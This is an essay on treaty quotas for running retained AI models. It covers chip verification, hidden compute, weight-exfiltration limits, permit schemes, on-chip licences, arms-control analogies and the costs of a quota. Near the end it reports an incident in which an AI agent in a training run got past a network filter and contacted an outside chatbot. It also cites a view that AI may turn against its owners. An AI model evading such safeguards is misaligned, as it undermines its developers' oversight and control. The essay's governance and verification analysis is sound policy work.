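|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1.5% of the projected stock at the end of 2026 | 800,000 | 8 million | 80 million |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

The last row matters most to an American verifier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

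The 98.5 per cent is a judgement about what two governments could do together, and nobody has tried it. Estimates from public sources are much less precise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap more than 40 times the 30,000 in the table. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from another category (*Changelog*, 2026). It had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to individual companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million. A government with access to sales records should do better than that, but 1.5 per cent looks optimistic if a rival is deliberately hiding chips.

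Searching for buildings helps only with large sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They admit that their detection threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they say a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

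Satellite images are more useful for checking declared sites. In case studies of data centres in Ajman and Memphis, FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't always match the activity visible from space.

A state could also use hidden chips to break a training cap. If it could link 300,000 of them in one place, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about an hour. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would still need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research. But a state could exceed an inference quota immediately by running an existing model on its hidden chips.

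The hidden share should shrink if inspectors control the supply of new chips. If the 300,000 chips stayed hidden while every new chip was registered, they would be about 0.6 per cent of a stock of 54 million. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement, though that search would be hard.

### The smallest breach a verifier could count on finding

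Suppose a state has *C* H100-equivalents, hides a share *s* of them, and could disguise a share *e* of the work on the declared ones. It could then run a retained model on up to *sC* + *e*(1 − *s*)*C* more H100-equivalents than it reports. Inspectors might discover a breach below this limit through a whistleblower or by luck, but they would be certain to detect only a larger one. The table gives the limit for a state the size of China and for one with ten times as many chips.

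| Chips located | Declared work that a state could disguise | 2 million H100-equivalents | 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1% | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 98.5% | 5% | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| 95% | 5% | 195,000 | 2 million |
| 85% | 5% | 385,000 | 3.9 million |

The first row assumes a more accurate check on declared work than anyone has demonstrated. Even then, the smaller state could exceed a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents by half, enough to run 500,000 extra instances at 10 per cent utilisation. In the second row, it could run more than twice the quota. The last row uses the 15 per cent error that intelligence agencies have made in estimating military assets.

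Rivals could therefore verify a quota on one retained model only if the quota were much larger than these amounts, or if the declared sites passed very strict checks. A quota of 1 million for a state with 2 million chips would leave room for an error of 130,000, but a quota that loose would do little to reduce the dangers that grow with volume. These figures are worst cases, because they assume that the state would use every hidden chip for the same retained model and that nobody involved would reveal this.

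### Copies of the weights outside monitored sites

A treaty could try to control the weights instead of finding every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the site. In Plan A, guards would search people for storage devices, and connections would be so slow that sending a model out would take decades. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes 116 days to send. If re-running computations limited unexplained traffic to 1 per cent of that rate, it would take 32 years. The limit would have to cover the whole site, since a thousand racks each sending at the reduced rate would need only 12 days.

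These precautions could work against thieves, but a government could copy the weights before the first inspector arrives, because every retained model exists before the treaty takes effect. No later inspection can prove that such a copy doesn't exist, because a one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer could swear that it had kept no other copies, and whistleblowers might contradict it, but a verifier would have to assume that a hostile government had one. The number of chips that government could hide, rather than its access to the weights, would then limit secret use.

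Verifiers can't limit the use of a published model by guarding its weights. At four bits per weight, gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, so anyone who has downloaded it can run it unnoticed. Consumer graphics chips are a further gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten, like most people who write about AI treaties, cover only specialised AI chips. Inspectors could still use registers, power meters and re-running to check how much a published model is used at large declared sites. They couldn't check its total use, so a quota could be enforced only against large operators.

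## How would a quota be set, shared out and enforced?

Governments would have to agree on a quota, divide it among countries and companies, and have a way to stop anyone who exceeded their share. A quota between rival states would have to be well above the 130,000 H100-equivalents that a state with 2 million might use unnoticed, because inspectors can't find every hidden chip.

### Choosing the number

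The simplest rule would freeze each retained model at its present level of use. Nobody would lose an existing service or have to calculate how much use is safe. But the quota would depend heavily on the date chosen as the base. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, so moving that date by a year could change the quota by a similar factor. If governments announced a future date, companies would run their models as much as they could until then. A past date would avoid this, but companies may not have kept the necessary records.

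A government worried mainly about jobs could start from the amount of AI labour it would tolerate. An instance can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so if both get the same amount done in an hour, one instance does the work of 4.2 employees. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States. If the government accepted AI doing the work of 1 per cent of them, it could allow about 380,000 instances. Running that many instances of the 100-billion-parameter model assumed earlier would take about 38,000 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation. The assumption about hourly output is the weak point. If an instance did ten times as much in an hour as a person, the quota would have to be 3,800 H100s. Regulators would need to measure output job by job, and do so again as companies learned to use the model better.

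Governments could also let the quota grow at a fixed rate. A quota that doubles every year is 32 times larger after five years, and one that quadruples is about 1,000 times larger. Fixed growth suits a government that wants time to adapt and expects to manage the risks better later. It is harder to justify for a model whose dangers nobody has resolved, because those dangers don't decrease at a fixed rate.

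Some proposals set a coarser limit. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Inspectors can measure power fairly easily, but a gigawatt limit allows more computing as chips become more efficient, and it doesn't distinguish retained models from permitted ones.

Other proposals would require companies to do more inference for customers. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company use at least 70 per cent of its computing for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Requiring 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause in development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes moving resources towards inference and new applications if automated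 AI research passes a danger threshold. Neither proposal would limit how much a retained model could be run.

### Plan A's tradable permits

Plan A, the joint American and Chinese regime, contains the most detailed proposal for a growth limit. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

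In their summary of an interview with project lead Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that countries use cap-and-trade for compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. In other accounts of the scenario, the limit changes over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a passage that allows production of robots and compute to grow fourfold a year. Forethought reports that, in a supplement, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. One doubling a year is therefore the top of the later range.

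Under cap-and-trade, a government fixes the total and issues permits that add up to it. Suppose one company would earn $3,000 from using another chip for a month and a second company would earn $1,000. If the second company holds the permit, it can sell the permit to the first for a price between those amounts. Both gain, and the total doesn't change. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that under Plan A, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend.

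The review quotes an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, with robot permits costing about $200,000 each. Selling all 80 million robot permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American, which is close to the $45,000 dividend the review reports for 2032. Astral Codex Ten gives a different path, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, because the scenario ties the dividend to compute. The reviewer thinks the permit price is too low, given the scenario's other assumptions, and expects economic growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year rather than over 80 per cent.

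Plan A's permits would cover new chips and robots, regardless of which models the chips run. They aren't meant to keep any model scarce. The plan's 2032 cap for the United States alone is 50,000 times as large as a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The closest thing in Plan A to a deployment quota concerns privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, reports three worldwide caps on inference, which depend on how much of the work auditors can see:

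| Records of the work | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| The company keeps no customer data | 100,000 |
| The company keeps data from only some requests, chosen by chance | 100 million |
| The company keeps the data | 100 billion |

A quota on retained models could copy this structure and allow more use where an auditor can check what the model is doing. Customers would give up privacy to get the larger allowance. The critique's objection is that almost the whole economy would run on AI that governments could read.

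Permits for retained models would also need separate markets for different uses, or the developer's own research division might outbid every customer.

### Dividing a quota between countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a joint programme of middle-sized powers, says the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A treaty that froze use at present shares would make that advantage permanent and leave many American allies with almost no quota. The Carnegie Endowment finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's single Indiana site for Anthropic, and that Italy, Australia and South Korea have no publicly known major sites in operation.

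The table divides a world quota of 1 million H100-equivalents in three ways. The first two rows use the shares Forethought reports from Plan A, before the deal and in 2040. The last row divides the quota by population.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the deal | 800,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan A's shares in 2040 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
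| Equal amounts per person | 40,000 | 170,000 | 790,000 |

China would be unlikely to accept the allocation in the first row, or the United States the one in the last. The review makes a similar point about robots, where the positions are reversed because China has more of them. It finds no natural compromise there and calls the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A package covering both inference and robots might be easier to agree on than a quota on inference alone, since each country could make concessions where it leads. China's share in the first row is also smaller than the 130,000 H100-equivalents that a state its size might hide.

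### The case against letting compute grow

Tom Davidson argues in a critique for Forethought that the growing stock of chips could make an intelligence explosion much faster if Plan A's deal collapsed. Plan A slows improvements in software while the computing stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

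A deployment quota has the same weakness if it limits only use. Companies would keep buying chips that they couldn't yet use for retained models, and could switch all of them to previously forbidden work on the day the agreement ended. A limit on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would prevent this.

Plan A tries to solve this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival state could destroy them if it detected a violation. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal. But Forethought points out that a state might not punish a violation, because the violator would strike back and destroy its data centres too. The strikes would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought would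 rather hold the number of chips fixed at first and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later more easily than they can destroy them.

The review questions whether speed is the main source of danger. It predicts that people would know more about making AI safe by the time any deal collapsed, which would reduce the danger. No evidence settles this, but the argument for keeping the number of chips low at first is persuasive because that choice is easier to reverse.

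Other critics focus on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When the two governments disagree about a training method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better one. He thought even this loose arrangement was much safer than the present situation, and said Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private inference. The critic answered that no government would let a rival cripple its economy without knowing the rules for avoiding it.

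In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification can't create a bargain where none exists. A deal that let China catch up would be hard to sell in Washington, and one that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. He prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions.

Most of these objections apply less strongly to a quota on existing models than to a plan for governing all AI research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban all new models but was willing to let companies keep offering those already in wide use, which he thought would probably not lead to a loss of human control.

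### Licences that run out

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes how chips could enforce a limit themselves. A metered licence would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which identifies it and which nobody can read out. The chip also holds the regulator's public key, which lets it recognise the regulator's signature.
2. The regulator sends the chip a signed licence for a fixed amount of work, measured in hours, FLOP or possibly tokens. The licence names the chip and has a serial number, so the operator can't use it twice or on another chip.
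3. The chip checks the signature, starts work and subtracts each operation from its balance.
4. Before the balance runs out, the operator requests another licence. The regulator adds up what it has already issued and compares the total with the quota.
5. If the regulator refuses, the chip stops when the balance reaches zero.

A quota of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. That would give a million H100s, each busy a tenth of the time, 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day apiece. If the regulator issued each chip a new licence every hour, it would sign 24 million a day, which is easy to automate.

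The length of the licence is a compromise between stopping violators quickly and avoiding accidental shutdowns. With hourly licences, a violator would lose the use of its chips within an hour, but a network fault at the regulator could also shut down a hospital's software. Monthly licences would make such accidents rare but let a violator keep running for up to a month. Plan A has a similar mechanism, in which American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. If Forethought is right about how fast an explosion could be by 2040, those messages would have to expire within minutes or hours.

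Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for instance any three of five. No single state could then switch off the chips or keep them running on its own. With only two signatories, either could block the chips' use if both had to sign, and neither could stop the other if one signature was enough.

A chip's meter counts operations whether the chip is running a retained model or a small permitted one. To limit a particular model, the licence would also have to name its weights, and the chip would have to check them when it loaded them. Like other on-chip methods, this would fail if a state broke into the chip and changed the counter.

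### Speed limits and closed groups of chips

A licence could also set a maximum speed. One way to do this is to give each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with and have its hardware refuse all others. If each list has fifteen entries and the lists match, the chips form closed groups of sixteen.

This prevents large training runs and limits how much computing power can go into a single answer. But it doesn't limit total use, because an operator can run a retained model on a thousand separate groups. A quota would therefore also need metered licences or a limit on the number of chips.

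### Chips that can run only approved models

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint (2026), propose a "hardwired pause", which would halt production of chips suitable for training. Factories could still make chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. The most restrictive of these have the model's structure and weights built into the circuits. As these chips became plentiful, states would phase out the older ones.

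They think the pause could last a decade or more, because only a few companies can supply the equipment. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Someone might train a small model unnoticed on a single computer, but going far beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They acknowledge that the pause could fail if states lost patience or didn't find most of the existing chips.

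The proposal is meant to keep inference abundant rather than limit it, but it could make a quota much easier to check. A chip with one model built into it can't run anything else, so the number of these chips times their speed gives the most inference that model can do on them. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory and wouldn't have to work out what each one was doing. This would work only after states had phased out general-purpose chips, which could still run a copy of the same model.

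Hardwiring has a serious safety drawback. If users discovered a dangerous fault in a retained model, the developer couldn't correct it by changing the weights. It would have to change the instructions and filters around the model, or replace the chips.

| Mechanism | What exists today | What a quota would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Metered licences | IBM and Intel have offered server capacity or features that customers unlock later, and Apple can lock lost phones remotely | A counter tied to particular weights that a hostile state can't alter |
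| Speed limits | Aguirre says current AI chips have the hardware for a first version | Agreed settings, and a limit on the number of groups |
| Messages from a rival state | A design in Plan A | Chips, and rules for when to withhold the messages |
| Model-specific chips | In existence, but not widely attractive because models go out of date quickly | A pause in new models, large-scale production and removal of older chips |

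The last row may change most if states adopt a training cap. Companies have little reason to build a model into a chip if a better one will appear in six months, but under a cap a retained model would stay useful for years.

### What New START and the chemical weapons ban counted

Two arms control treaties let states keep a limited quantity of something dangerous. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Both sides had seven years to meet the limits.

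Article III counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, but it counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles. The negotiators accepted this because bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime. Inspectors would find none on a parked bomber, and counting its full load would include weapons that might not exist.

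Regulators of a quota would also have to choose between an accurate unit and one they can check. They could count every H100-equivalent at a site as running the retained model, whatever it was doing. This would overcount badly at some sites, but both sides would know the figure in advance, and the operator could lower it by moving other work elsewhere. New START also let each side choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers under the limits, and a quota could similarly let a state divide its allowance among its retained models.

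The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, for research, medicine and protection against attack. Each state may hold at most one tonne in total and acquire at most one tonne a year. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined, so its allowance was about one forty-thousandth of its old stockpile. The same fraction of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would be about 500 chips.

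The convention limits how fast a state can make these agents as well as how much it can hold. A state that makes them in quantity must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year don't have to declare it, because negotiators left out amounts too small to be worth checking. A quota could copy this by limiting the number of sites that may hold a retained model, the number of chips at each site and the total use.

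### Where the likeness fails

A state has to manufacture each warhead and each kilogram of sarin, but it can copy a model's weights onto a pocket-sized drive. The UN brief notes that governments can restrict access to computing power because it is physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A quota therefore has to control what chips do, since they are the only part of AI that, like missiles, must be manufactured.

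The models a data centre runs can also change within minutes. It can run a small permitted model when inspectors arrive and a retained model after they leave, whereas a missile's warheads stay in place until engineers remove them. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, but a quota would need almost continuous monitoring.

Warheads deter without being fired, and few people notice if a government retires some. People use AI models every day, so every reduction takes a service away from someone. A retained model also becomes more useful with better software, unlike a tonne of sarin. Kokotajlo adds that a nuclear arsenal is unlikely to turn against its owner, but he thinks AI would more likely than not do so under present conditions. Leaders who came to share that view would have a reason to limit their own AI whatever a rival did, a reason nuclear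 powers mostly lacked.

### What a quota would cost

The number of people who lose a service depends on how the company cuts back. By the earlier figures, 100,000 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day. Suppose a service has 400 million light users who each use 10,000 tokens a day and 1 million heavy users who each use 800,000. Together they need 4.8 trillion tokens a day, half a trillion more than the chips produce. The company could make up the difference by dropping either 625,000 heavy users or 50 million light ones. Heavy users generally pay more, so the company would have a financial reason to drop light users first unless the quota forbade it.

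It could also raise prices until demand fell. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company with a million H100-equivalents uses about 210,000 to serve customers. If all that work ran on retained models, a quota of 100,000 would cut it by more than half. The table shows the effect on prices and revenue at three illustrative levels of price sensitivity. At the middle level, each 1 per cent rise in price reduces use by about 1 per cent.

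| How customers respond to higher prices | Price needed to fit the quota | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (0.5 per cent less use) | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Proportionally (1 per cent less use) | 2.1 times | Unchanged |
| Strongly (2 per cent less use) | 1.4 times | 69 per cent |

Whether a quota harms a company therefore depends mainly on whether its customers have an alternative. If a model below the cap can do the work, even using several times as many tokens, customers will move and the last row applies. Programmers and researchers who need the strongest model might stay and pay much more. Published models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would also attract customers, since nobody can count their use outside large sites. The quota would therefore restrict these models less than the ones regulators can monitor.

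In the top row, the quota would more than double the company's revenue by making its model scarce. The Berkeley professors warn that their pause could likewise turn developers of existing models into privileged monopolists. If governments auctioned the allowance instead of giving it away, most of the extra money would go to the public, as in Plan A. Monitoring would be cheap by comparison. Rodriguez and Cox put its cost at an initial few billion dollars for verification hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

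### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A developer can stop much of its own use at short notice. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a pause covering its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause applied to all other training and evaluation and to inference with tools, in which a model can act on other software rather than only write text. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

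The pause supports setting quotas by type of use, because OpenAI singled out work with tools instead of cutting every use by the same proportion. It is weak evidence about what customers would lose, since news reports described it mainly as a halt to training. OpenAI also acted voluntarily on its own systems. A regulator who ordered a company to do the same would need a way to check that it had complied, and a rival state would need a much more reliable way to check.

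### Why a state might leave

According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 6 per cent a year, and at that rate the agreement would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting twenty years without either. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as the precedent. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

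The Berkeley professors argue that states can resist the temptation to cheat because they gain more from years of cooperation than from one violation. This depends on how long they expect the cooperation to last. Suppose an agreement is worth one unit a year to a state and has a 6 per cent chance of ending each year whatever the state does. Its expected future benefit is then just over 15 units, and the state gains by leaving only if leaving brings more than that. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, anything above 4 units is enough, so doubts about whether an agreement will last can help to end it.

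An inference quota is especially vulnerable to a sudden exit. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, but a state needs far longer to build a large arsenal. A state leaving an inference quota would already have the model and probably the chips, so it could go from the permitted level to full use within hours. Chip licences that need a rival's signature would delay it only until it replaced or broke into the chips.
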